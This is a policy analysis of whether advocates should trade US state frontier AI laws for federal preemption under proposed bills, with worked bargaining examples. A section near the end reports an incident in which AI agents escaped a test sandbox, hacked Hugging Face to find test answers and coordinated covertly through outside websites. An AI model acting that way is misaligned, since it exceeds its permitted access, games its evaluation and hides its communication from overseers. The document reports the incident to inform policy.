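Mowshowitz also worried about the draft's effect on negotiations. Legislators treat a company's draft as its opening offer and expect to end up with something weaker. If the developer best known for its concern about safety proposes less than the FRONTIER Act, a legislator who wants the full Act can look extreme. Hashim feared that Congress would pass a weak law and then consider the subject closed. Both object mainly to a company supporting less than Congress has already proposed, rather than to company support itself.

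The companies' record in the states is a better guide to what advocates should get in return for preemption. OpenAI backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and Anthropic has also supported state transparency laws, though none of these laws protected either company from other states' requirements. Developers have thus accepted published plans, incident reports and, in OpenAI's case, yearly audits without getting preemption. An advocate who gives up state authority only to win those duties is giving up too much. Advocates would gain more if they traded preemption for duties that companies resist, such as detailed federal rules for safety plans and a usable power to halt a model.

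But some members of Congress may demand preemption even for duties that developers already accept. Cimino wrote that some members have deep reservations about any AI law that does not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. If a bill needs their votes, developers' willingness to accept audits will not be enough to pass it.

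## How much bargaining power do the state frontier laws give?

State laws give safety advocates something to trade because companies dislike following many different rules and fear stricter ones to come. A company that expects state rules to be a heavy burden should accept fairly demanding federal duties in return for preemption. Each law that a state passes, or looks likely to pass, adds to that expected burden, so the company would accept stricter federal duties to avoid it. Advocates should also ask for more with each law, because they would be giving up more.

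Companies have no votes in Congress, so the pressure has to work through politicians. Axios reported on June 8, 2026 that the Trump administration was "feeling the heat" as states passed stronger AI laws, and was negotiating with Congress to override some of them. But the White House was offering to support children's online safety and anti-deepfake bills in return, and Senator Blackburn was leading the talks. State laws can get federal politicians to negotiate, but safety advocates may still gain nothing if someone else negotiates the terms.

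### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the frontier laws already in force cost the industry $40 million a year. Companies spend $30 million of that on work that makes models safer and $10 million on filing the same information in different formats. A fourth state is considering a testing law that would add the same costs again, and everyone gives it a 50 per cent chance of passing. Preemption would remove the existing laws and block the new one. Assume that a dollar spent on federal duties buys as much safety as a dollar of useful work under state law.

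Companies would accept a federal law costing them at most $60 million, which is the $40 million they pay now plus half of the $40 million they might have to pay. Advocates care only about the useful work, so they would accept no less than $45 million, which is $30 million plus half of another $30 million.

| What the fourth state does | Most that companies would concede | Least that advocates would take |
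|---|---|---|
| Has not decided | $60 million | $45 million |
| Passes the testing law | $80 million | $60 million |
| Rejects it | $40 million | $30 million |
| Copies an existing law instead, adding $2 million in filing costs | $42 million | $30 million |

While the state is deciding, a federal bill that costs companies $50 million would suit both sides. Advocates should refuse that bill if the state passes its law, and companies should refuse it if the state rejects the law. A new state law therefore raises both the least that advocates should accept and the most that companies should accept, and the range of possible deals widens only by the cost of the extra duplicated paperwork.

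If the fourth state passed a law that cost $40 million and made nobody safer, companies would concede up to $80 million while advocates would still settle for $30 million. A bad law therefore creates the most room for a deal in theory, but it may instead persuade Congress to abolish state laws without giving advocates anything in return. Bullock cites Colorado's AI Act, which critics considered burdensome and which generated considerable support for broad federal preemption before it took effect.

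### Do matching laws make a weaker bargaining chip?

The sponsors of the state frontier laws mostly avoided Colorado's path by copying one another. Illinois legislators modelled their act substantially on California's and New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The June letter that Demand Progress organised against GAAIA calls the few state laws "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting" and says the patchwork industry fears has not appeared. Yet Levi and colleagues, writing for the law firm Skadden, described the Illinois act as an addition to "an emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are partly right, since the core duties match but only Illinois requires an audit.

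A developer can handle differences like these by following the strictest state's law everywhere. Its compliance costs then depend mainly on how strict that state is, and another state that copies the same template adds very little. The complaint about a patchwork is therefore weaker than companies suggest. Companies would still gain from preemption, mostly because it would stop states from adding new requirements. New York copied California's law and added a regulator with power to write rules, and Illinois then added audits.

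That threat was still small in September 2025, when the Carnegie Endowment found that no outlier state was about to set national AI policy and that the few state proposals aimed at developers mostly concerned transparency. Colorado was the exception, and other states had declined to follow it.

New York gave up some bargaining power when it amended its RAISE Act to be closer to California's law. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 required reasonable safeguards and told developers not to release models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The amended act has no such rule. Removing a state's power to punish unsafe releases would have been worth more to companies than removing another duty to publish a plan.

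Harmonising state laws also makes them harder to preempt without offering something in return. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that aligned laws in California and New York could be stronger against federal preemption. Supporters of preemption struggle to argue that companies face contradictory rules when the rules are nearly the same. Advocates who back matching laws accept a smaller federal concession in exchange for a better chance that the state laws survive until a deal is made.

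### What SB 53 concedes in advance

California has already offered to stand aside on one subject. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers may be able to follow federal rules on incident reporting in place of the state's. It would work as follows:

1. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The federal document must be intended to deal with catastrophic risk, but it need not send any reports to California.
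2. A developer that wants to use the federal rules tells the Office.
3. The developer then satisfies California's reporting rules by following the federal ones. If it breaks the federal rules, it has also broken California law, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty.
4. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

The state thus gives up its own deadline and its right to receive the reports. Companies could get uniform incident reporting this way without preemption, so they have little reason to make concessions in Congress to get it. California keeps the power to decide whether the federal rules are good enough and to punish companies that break them. It could even enforce voluntary federal guidance against a developer that chose to follow it.

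GAAIA might not have qualified. Its 15-day deadline matched California's, but it didn't cover incidents in which a model deceives its developer, so the Office could have decided it wasn't equivalent. The FRONTIER Act probably would qualify, because it has a shorter deadline and covers those incidents.

None of this applies to safety plans or to the reports that accompany new models. California conceded nothing by having SB 53 yield to federal preemption, because the Constitution already requires that. It did make a concession in a less noticed clause, under which the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. An agency could therefore override parts of SB 53 for one company without Congress passing a law.

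Illinois offered to accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only one with comparable audits. Congress could therefore bring at least Illinois under a uniform standard without preemption by including such audits.

### How the Illinois audit changed the federal bills

The Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 by May 29, 2026, when LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists it as enrolled. Obernolte and Trahan released GAAIA six days later. *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the timing was "probably not a coincidence" and notes that the federal draft expands on the Illinois audit.

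Six days is too short to design a licensing system for assessors, though, and the sponsors had been negotiating for months. They also had other state bills to draw on. Legislators in Illinois and Michigan had introduced bills with audit requirements by November 2025, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Early versions of a Virginia bill would have licensed independent verifiers much as GAAIA proposed to, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the enacted version only orders a study. State proposals in general probably influenced GAAIA more than the passage of SB 315 did.

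The changes the sponsors made between June and July are better evidence. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, and the FRONTIER Act followed on July 23.

| | Illinois: SB 315 | GAAIA, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks compliance with the safety plan? | An outside auditor, yearly | An IVO, twice a year | An outside auditor, yearly |
| Who judges whether safeguards are adequate? | Nobody | An IVO, for every large developer | An IVO, for very large developers only |
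| Deadline for ordinary incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Must developers report models that deceive them? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must large developers file ownership information? | Yes | No | Yes |

Even the wording of the U.S. House of Representatives bill moved closer to Illinois's. Bullock quotes the state's requirement that audits be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and that auditors have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". The House bill calls for audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", and uses the identical phrase about competence.

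In the first two rows, GAAIA was already stricter than Illinois's law, and the sponsors relaxed it. They made the compliance check less frequent and excused all but the biggest companies from having their safeguards judged. Illinois's law seems to have been a reference point for the whole negotiation, which helped advocates where the federal draft was weaker but may have hurt them where it was stricter.

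Fear of the Illinois law, which OpenAI had supported, is also unlikely to be the main reason companies agreed to audits. The sponsors had a more obvious reason to match Illinois, because they needed votes from both parties and a bill that overrode the country's only audit requirement without a comparable replacement would have been easy to attack.

### What else could have moved Congress?

In about a year, the federal offer went from a moratorium with no duties to a bill with audits, licensed assessors and emergency orders. Ball's disclosure proposal came in between. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that its burden was as modest as companies "could possibly hope" to bear in exchange for three years of preemption. If state laws caused the whole change, they give safety advocates a great deal of bargaining power, but there are at least three other explanations.

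The Senate's rules are one source of bargaining power for safety advocates. Bullock wrote in November 2025 that a new moratorium passed in the ordinary way would need seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, so its supporters would have to offer real federal policy along with it. He made that prediction before Illinois had passed its audit law and before New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act. The filibuster would have given safety advocates some bargaining power even if California had been the only state to act.

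State laws alone do not seem to have been enough to win concessions from the White House. By March 2026 SB 53 was in force and New York had a law too, but the White House framework published that month still proposed almost no duties for developers. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, as Bullock describes, the administration ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test the cyber capabilities of frontier models before release.

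The administration's behaviour may also have mattered. Out of Control argues that the White House's unpredictable blocking of model releases made both parties want a larger role for Congress, and left more room than ever for a deal on how companies develop models. This would explain why the FRONTIER Act includes emergency orders, which none of the three state laws do. The unpredictability also gives companies a reason, unrelated to the states, to want a federal law.

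These events explain better than the state laws do why Congress took up a serious frontier bill in 2026. But they don't explain why the bill contains a 72-hour deadline, ownership filings and a paragraph that closely follows the Illinois audit provision. The state laws probably had more effect on what Congress offered than on whether it offered anything.

### Sell now or wait?

Leicht made the fullest case for making the trade early. He expected safety advocates to lose influence, and he thought they were drawing the wrong lesson from the moratorium's defeat. Every group opposed the moratorium because it threatened the state law they cared about most, but those groups would have no reason to fight for frontier rules in particular. By this logic, the narrower July bill is more dangerous to safety advocates than the moratorium was, because it threatens mostly their laws and gives their allies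 less reason to help.

He also wanted quiet talks partly because a public offer can make the side making it look weak. He warned that Ball's public proposal could suggest to safety advocates that industry was too weak to win preemption alone, and that a public offer from the advocates could make them look desperate.

The groups behind the June letter held the opposite view. They objected to freezing state work for three years "at the very moment the technology is moving fastest". Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation also wanted states to remain free to act. Andy Jung favors preemption, but his warning that it gets harder as states pass more laws supports their view.

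Bullock falls between the two camps. In his July article he predicted that states would pass laws between 2027 and 2029 that were politically unrealistic in 2026, and he refused to give up those future laws for GAAIA. But he also thought that doing nothing indefinitely was no longer defensible, and he was willing to trade the existing state laws for equivalent federal ones.

The invented numbers help show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose any deal lands halfway between the two limits. A deal today would cost companies $52.5 million. A deal made after the fourth state decides would cost them $70 million if the state passes the law and $35 million if it doesn't. At even odds, the average is also $52.5 million. Advocates gain nothing on average by waiting, because companies have already allowed for the chance of a new law.

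Advocates gain by waiting only if they are right to expect more from the states than companies do. If the true chance of the law passing is 80 per cent and companies still believe it is 50, advocates can expect $63 million by waiting, which is more than companies would concede today. But there may also be a one-in-five chance, which companies have overlooked, that Congress or the courts will remove every state law and give advocates nothing in return. If so, and if the law has only a 50 per cent chance of passing, advocates can expect $42 million by waiting and should make a deal now. Leicht thought the safety side was too optimistic about its future, while Carson and the June signatories were betting that states would keep legislating.

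So far, advocates have gained by waiting. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation listed four things that SB 53 lacked as a federal standard: a way to verify that companies keep their commitments, standards for those commitments, a way for officials to update the rules, and emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 includes verification, standards and emergency powers. It gives officials only some power to update the rules, since they can revise the requirements for safety plans but can raise, not lower, the thresholds for coverage. The group still asked for critical changes, many of them to the preemption clause. This fits the worked example, in which a stronger set of state laws raises both what advocates should demand and what companies should concede.

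States are less certain to keep passing new laws than the groups that want to wait suggest. Tennessee legislators gutted a frontier bill after the White House intervened, and similar bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah stalled or changed under federal pressure, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. The three states that have enacted frontier laws all have Democratic governors. If Republican states keep backing down, advocates will have to get new bargaining power mostly from laws in Democratic states.

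A fourth copy of SB 53 would add little bargaining power, so advocates who want to wait should care less about how many states pass frontier laws than about whether one of them goes further than Illinois. Virginia's study of licensed verifiers could lead to such a law. A state rule against releasing unsafe models, like the one New York dropped, would add more bargaining power.

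## Can the federal side be trusted to carry out its half of the deal?

Even if safety advocates negotiate good terms in exchange for the state laws, the federal government still has to carry out its side. The federal duties need officials to write rules, license assessors, read reports and sue companies that break the law, and those officials need money from Congress and an administration that wants the work done. The ban on state laws needs no staff or budget, and companies could cite it in court the day the president signed it. If the administration lost interest after enactment, companies would keep their protection from the states while the public got much less than the bill promised.

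The administration's record gives advocates reason to worry. Between December 2025 and the autumn of 2026, it worked hard to stop states from regulating AI, and most of what it asked of developers was voluntary.

### The campaign against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, after Congress had left preemption out of the defence bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the text, which gave federal agencies several ways to put pressure on states:

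- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws. States with such laws would lose federal broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks, as far as the law allowed.
- All agencies had to consider attaching conditions to their discretionary grants. A state with a conflicting AI law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it received the money.
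- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when federal consumer law preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

Parts of the order could apply to the frontier laws. It told Commerce to look for state laws that force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment, and the frontier laws consist largely of disclosure and reporting duties. The order also listed subjects that the administration's proposal to Congress should leave to the states, including child safety and state procurement, but the list did not include catastrophic risk.

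A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts the order with airline deregulation, where Congress displaced state law, and concludes that creating the task force did not by itself displace any state law. Judging by Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), neither the task force nor the FTC had won a court ruling by late November 2026 that federal law overrides a state AI law.

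Legal pressure can lead a state to weaken its law even without a court ruling, though. The developer xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026 over its law against algorithmic discrimination. Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the law itself compelled discrimination, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). On May 14, before any court had ruled, Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement. The original law already had many critics, so the litigation may not have been decisive.

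In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which an AI company deceives consumers if it secretly steers a model's answers towards an ideological goal, even if it does so to obey a state law. The FTC (2026) described Colorado's law as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with the federal scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied in comments that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws (EPIC, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that no court has tested the theory and that state transparency and risk-management rules can arguably coexist with it. A developer that publishes an honest safety plan misleads nobody, so the proposal threatens SB 53 much less than it threatens a discrimination law.

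The timing of the FTC's statement may matter more than its content. Moriarty (2026) recounts in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the order gave the agency 90 days to issue it. The statement appeared after 202 days, and only as a draft for comment. The Justice Department, by contrast, announced its litigation task force on day 29. The FRONTIER Act would give a new office 180 days to write several sets of binding rules, all subject to public comment. If an established agency can be almost four months late with a non-binding statement that the president personally ordered, the new office could easily miss its deadline even if no one meant to sabotage the law.

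### The White House letter to Utah

The dispute over Doug Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, is better evidence about frontier safety, because the bill included much of what the FRONTIER Act would later require and used the same computing threshold. Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. They would also have needed a child protection plan for widely used chatbots, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

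On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Fiefia, had defied the White House but still beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary, with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

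The White House may have objected to the duties themselves or only to a state imposing them. An administration that dislikes state regulation could still enforce a federal law faithfully, but one that dislikes safety plans and incident reports probably would not. The legislative framework published five weeks later suggests that the objection was to the duties themselves. The White House could have proposed the same duties for the whole country, but its framework contained almost no requirements for developers.

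### What the administration has done about frontier risk

Both the Utah letter and the framework came before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the administration's behaviour changed afterwards. On June 2 the president signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order stating that advanced AI raised national security questions requiring coordinated action. In the same order he refused to "stifle" innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and created a voluntary scheme for examining models before release. Ten days later the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5.

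The Fable 5 episode suggests that this White House would sometimes restrict an AI company, but it was a single improvised decision about one model. Administering the FRONTIER Act would require officials to review incident reports, update rules every year and check whether assessors are independent, mostly without a crisis to hold their attention.

President Trump's statements in September were no more reassuring. Axios reported that he had dismissed calls for guardrails on AI and said the only one it needed was a strong and smart president. Then, on September 29, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company would:

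- control and monitor its models during training and deployment, including to stop them from hacking other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work;
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator on the same question;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord calls for audits like those in the FRONTIER Act, but without government involvement. The auditors would report to the company's board, and the four commitments don't require the company to publish the results or send them to an official. A company that broke its promise would face no penalty. The president described the approach as "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On the day of the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather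 than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The accord could still help someone trying to pass or enforce a federal law. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. The accord also says, as quoted in The Western Journal, that binding rules may become sensible as AI advances. A president who has signed that statement would find it awkward to call mandatory audits unacceptable. But he could also argue that the accord makes a law unnecessary, and so far his administration has acted in a way closer to that position.

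Another reason for doubt is that the Justice Department group that inherited the campaign against state AI laws would probably help decide whether to sue developers under the federal one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US Attorney General would bring most cases against developers that break the law. On October 13, Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate the department's AI work. It took over the earlier task force's open matters and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Its duties include coordinating the department's civil suits over AI and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). However, one of its leaders, Stephen Weiss, said that the department plans to press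 companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave.

Distrust of this administration is only partly a reason to doubt the law itself. The president's term ends in January 2029, and the FRONTIER Act has no expiration date, so later administrations would run it for much longer. But the current administration would write the first rules and choose the first Under Secretary.

### What would start when?

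The preemption clause, section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, has no starting date. A federal statute normally takes effect when the president signs it unless it says otherwise, so the ban on state requirements would begin immediately. The table shows how the bill, as introduced in July, would work if the president signed it on March 1, 2027.

| Provision | When it starts | Date in the example |
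|---|---|---|
| Ban on state rules about risk transparency, audits and incident reports | On enactment | March 1, 2027 |
| Emergency orders | On enactment | March 1, 2027 |
| Report on each new model | On enactment | First release after March 1, 2027 |
| Minimum requirements for safety plans, rules for licensing IVOs, and a channel for incident reports | Within 180 days | August 28, 2027 |
| Safety plans, ownership filings and the hiring of a yearly auditor | Within one year | March 1, 2028 |
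| Hiring of an IVO by very large developers | Within one year of the first IVO being licensed and ready for work | No fixed date |

Section 9 would probably displace the three state frontier laws, but this is not certain because the word "new" is undefined. If it does, the gap would differ for each duty.

**Safety plans** would have the longest gap with a fixed end. For a year, no law would require large developers to publish or follow a plan. Most would probably leave their existing plans online, since removing them would attract attention, but a company could weaken its plan during that year without having to justify the change. Reports on new models would start immediately, but the risk assessments in them are those the developer carries out under its safety plan, which the federal law would not require for the first year.

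**Incident reports** depend on the new office because the bill requires developers to report within 72 hours through a channel that the Under Secretary must create. Developers cannot comply until it exists. In the example, someone could steal a model's weights in May 2027 and the developer might have no working duty to tell any government. The separate duty to alert law enforcement within 24 hours does not depend on the channel, but it applies only if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

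**Yearly audits** would have a short gap. Illinois's requirement is due to begin on January 1, 2028, two months before the federal one in this example. But the federal bill only requires the developer to have hired an auditor when the federal requirement begins, and it sets no deadline for finishing the first audit.

**IVO assessments** might never start, because very large developers would have no duty to hire an IVO if no applicant ever got a licence. If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO on March 1, 2028, these developers would have until March 2029 to hire one, and the first assessment could come as late as September 2029. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would have to report on the IVO market every year, so Congress would find out if no licences had been issued, but this would not automatically trigger any action.

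Carson of ARI was right that a market for assessors could take years to develop, but none of the state laws requires an assessor to judge whether safeguards are adequate, so the delay would only postpone a new requirement. The real loss would be the year without required plans and the months without incident reports. Granting AVERI's request, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, to keep state laws until their federal replacements are ready would close both gaps. Companies would only have to keep obeying laws that they already follow or are about to.

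The bill also protects against a passive administration better than skeptics sometimes assume. Even if the Under Secretary never wrote a rule, the statute itself would require large developers to publish a plan, follow it and, after a year, hire auditors. The result would be something like SB 53 with an audit requirement. It would lack a minimum standard for the quality of the plans and independent judgement of safeguards, the two improvements that most justify the trade.

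Funding is another weak point. The bill lets the Under Secretary charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Reviewing incidents and supervising IVOs would depend on how much money Congress chose to provide.

### How likely does follow-through have to be?

A simple calculation shows how much trust the trade requires. Let *F* be the value of the federal law if the government carries it out, *S* the value of the state authority that advocates give up, and *p* the chance that the government follows through. Suppose the federal law is worth nothing if it does not. With immediate preemption, the trade is worth *p* × *F* on average, so advocates should accept only if

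*p* × *F* > *S*, or *p* > *S*/*F*.

Suppose the federal law is worth 100 and the state authority, *S*, is worth 40. Advocates should accept the deal if they think the chance of follow-through is above 40 per cent. If the states look likely to pass stronger laws, *S* might rise to 70, and advocates would then need to think the chance is above 70 per cent. Two people who agree on how likely the administration is to follow through can therefore disagree about the deal. Bullock thought that states had no realistic way to demand better safety plans from companies like xAI, which implies a low value for *S*. The groups that signed the June letter expected much more from future state laws.

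Now suppose that state laws stay in force until the federal rules are operating. If the government follows through, advocates get *F*. If it does not, they still have *S*. They should accept if

*p* × *F* + (1 − *p*) × *S* > *S*,

which simplifies to *F* > *S* whenever *p* is above zero. The probability drops out. With only a 30 per cent chance of follow-through, immediate preemption is worth 30, which is less than the 40 that advocates already have. Delayed preemption is worth 58. Someone who distrusts the administration should therefore care far more about the start date than about most of the other drafting points.

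A neglected FRONTIER Act would still have some value, since some duties would apply even if no rules were issued. If the neglected version is worth 20 rather than nothing, the required chance under immediate preemption falls from 40 per cent to 25. The state laws are also at risk. If there is a one-in-four chance that federal lawsuits or funding threats will make them useless anyway, *S* is worth 30 on average instead of 40. A hostile administration weakens both the federal law and the state laws, although its success in Utah and Colorado does not show that it could weaken an enacted frontier law in California.

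The biggest omission is later non-enforcement. The government might write the rules, which would end the state laws, and then stop enforcing them. Let *q* be the chance that enforcement continues once the rules are operating, and suppose that an unenforced law is worth nothing. Delayed preemption is then worth accepting only if *q* × *F* > *S*. In the example, *q* has to exceed 40 per cent, the same threshold that delay seemed to have removed, because delay protects advocates only if the government never writes the rules.

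### Making preemption depend on performance

Congress could guard against non-enforcement by letting state laws take effect again if the federal system stops working. Advocates would then fall back on *S* whenever enforcement ended, so the trade would again be worth accepting whenever *F* exceeds *S*. SB 53 already takes this approach to any federal incident-reporting standard that California accepts in place of its own.

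The difficulty is deciding who judges whether the federal system works, and the Clean Air Act is a warning. According to Mondaq, the act sharply limits states' power to regulate emissions from new vehicles unless the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. California has used such waivers to set stricter standards than the federal ones. In 2019 the first Trump administration withdrew a waiver California already held, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and in 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled several others. The arrangement let California lead for decades, but the state's authority now depends on who controls Washington.

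If a frontier law let the Commerce Secretary declare the federal rules "ready", an administration eager to end the state laws could do so as soon as it had published a thin set of rules. Events that anyone can verify would be better triggers for ending state laws. For example, Congress could end a state's audit requirement only after developers had published their first federal audits, and revive it if a year passed without new ones. Proving that an agency enforces the law too weakly would be much harder, because courts usually let prosecutors choose their own cases.

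Delayed preemption would also give companies a reason to want the Commerce Department to finish its rules. Under the bill as introduced, they would have preemption from the first day and little reason to hurry the rules along. If preemption had to wait for the rules, the companies most eager for national uniformity would lobby hardest for the department to finish them.

State enforcement helps with a different failure, when federal rules exist but the Justice Department will not sue. State attorneys general seem willing to sue. On October 14, 2026, eight of them filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own states' courts, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to the IAPP. Those suits rest on general laws against unfair and deceptive practices, which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place.

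But the Act's provisions for state enforcement have two weaknesses that its supporters have largely overlooked. An attorney general could sue over missing safety plans or audits only after opting in to receive federal reports, under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, developers could argue that no state had validly opted in. A federal suit would also pause a state's case over the same violations. The state could resume its case if the federal one ended without a binding decision on the merits, but the bill does not guarantee this if the Justice Department obtained a binding judgment on lenient terms. Congress could fix the first problem by making the opt-in automatic, and the second by letting states object to a settlement.

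Even with these changes, a state short of money could keep its frontier law but agree not to enforce it in exchange for federal grants. Executive Order 14365 contemplates grants that require a state not to enforce its own AI laws, and nothing in the FRONTIER Act forbids such conditions. Advocates who win delayed preemption would need Congress to prohibit those agreements too.

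## Who could act fastest after an AI disaster?

Preempting state AI laws might slow the country's response to an AI disaster, even if officials faithfully enforced the federal law that replaced them. Voters rarely demand rules against a danger until they have seen it cause harm, and companies find it harder to lobby against new laws while a disaster is in the news. State legislatures are better placed than Congress to act during that period, because in most states one party controls both chambers and the governorship, and a simple majority is usually enough to pass a bill. If the leaders agree, a state can pass a law in weeks. Preemption would stop states from acting when their speed was most useful, and the public might have lost interest by the time Congress let them act again.

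Some Republican state legislators argue for state action on AI against their own party's White House. Tracy Pennycuick, a Pennsylvania state senator, said that states see problems first and can "pivot and act quickly", according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). Brad Carson had raised a similar objection to GAAIA in June.

Doug Fiefia put the argument most briefly at the December 1 panel, where Keith reported him saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His remark fits GAAIA's three-year freeze, but the FRONTIER Act's ban is permanent, though narrower, and a state that needed one of the forbidden rules could wait much longer. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, so his remark is better evidence that legislators fear being barred from acting than that states should control frontier models.

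### The July 2026 attack

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the closest thing yet to a test of the argument. It was a serious security breach with no known injuries, so it can show how governments respond to a warning, but not to mass casualties.

During a hacking test, OpenAI's agents found an unknown flaw in the one service that linked their test environment to the outside, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board they could use to communicate with each other, and about 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible.

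Anthropic then reported on July 30 that its models had got into outside systems three times, and Meta disclosed an incident too. OpenAI's agents had also used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate without permission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*.

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. A deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of the law, which covers few incidents that hurt nobody.

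The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because it covers loss of control even when no one is injured and makes no exception for tests. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, so federal officials might have heard about the problem two months before the public. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI could have argued that the early signs did not qualify.

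### Who responded, and when?

The table counts days from OpenAI's disclosure on July 21. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* covers the first responses in Washington. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) covers the Senate hearing. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) covers the legislators' call for a safety pact.

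| Who | What they did | Date | Days | Was it a response to the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act | July 23 | 2 | No, the sponsors were already working on it |
| Congress | Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill requiring "kill switches" for AI models | By August 4 | Within 14 | At least partly, since they cited the attack |
| White House | Planned to share a framework for voluntary testing of models with companies | August 4 | 14 | No, it followed from an executive order in June |
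| California | Legislators held a hearing | August 10 | 20 | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois | Three legislators called for an industry safety pact | September 4 | 45 | Yes, but the call had no legal force |
| California | Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation | By September 9 | Within 50 | Yes |
| California | The legislature passed the four AI bills that OpenAI endorsed | By September 9 | Within 50 | No, they were already under way |
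| Congress | Sen. Josh Hawley opened a subcommittee investigation | September 9 | 50 | Yes |
| White House | The president and six companies signed a voluntary accord | September 29 | 70 | Probably, since they promised to stop models from hacking |
| Congress | Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing | September 30 | 71 | Yes |
| Federal agencies | The Justice Department created its Super Intelligence Task Force | October 13 | 84 | Unclear, since it also took over existing work |

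None of the state measures was a new law written because of the attack. California legislators normally have to introduce bills by February, so the four that passed were under way before July. The attack may have won them votes or changed their wording, but they are not evidence that a state can write and pass a frontier law in weeks.

Timing is partly to blame. New York's and Illinois's regular sessions had ended before July, and Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days at the start of the year. A governor can call legislators back, but is likely to do so only if he or she wants a new law. The same attack in February would have been a fairer test of what states can do.

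California came closest to a direct legislative response. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, in the final days of California's legislative session, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. None of the four bills OpenAI endorsed in September made that change.

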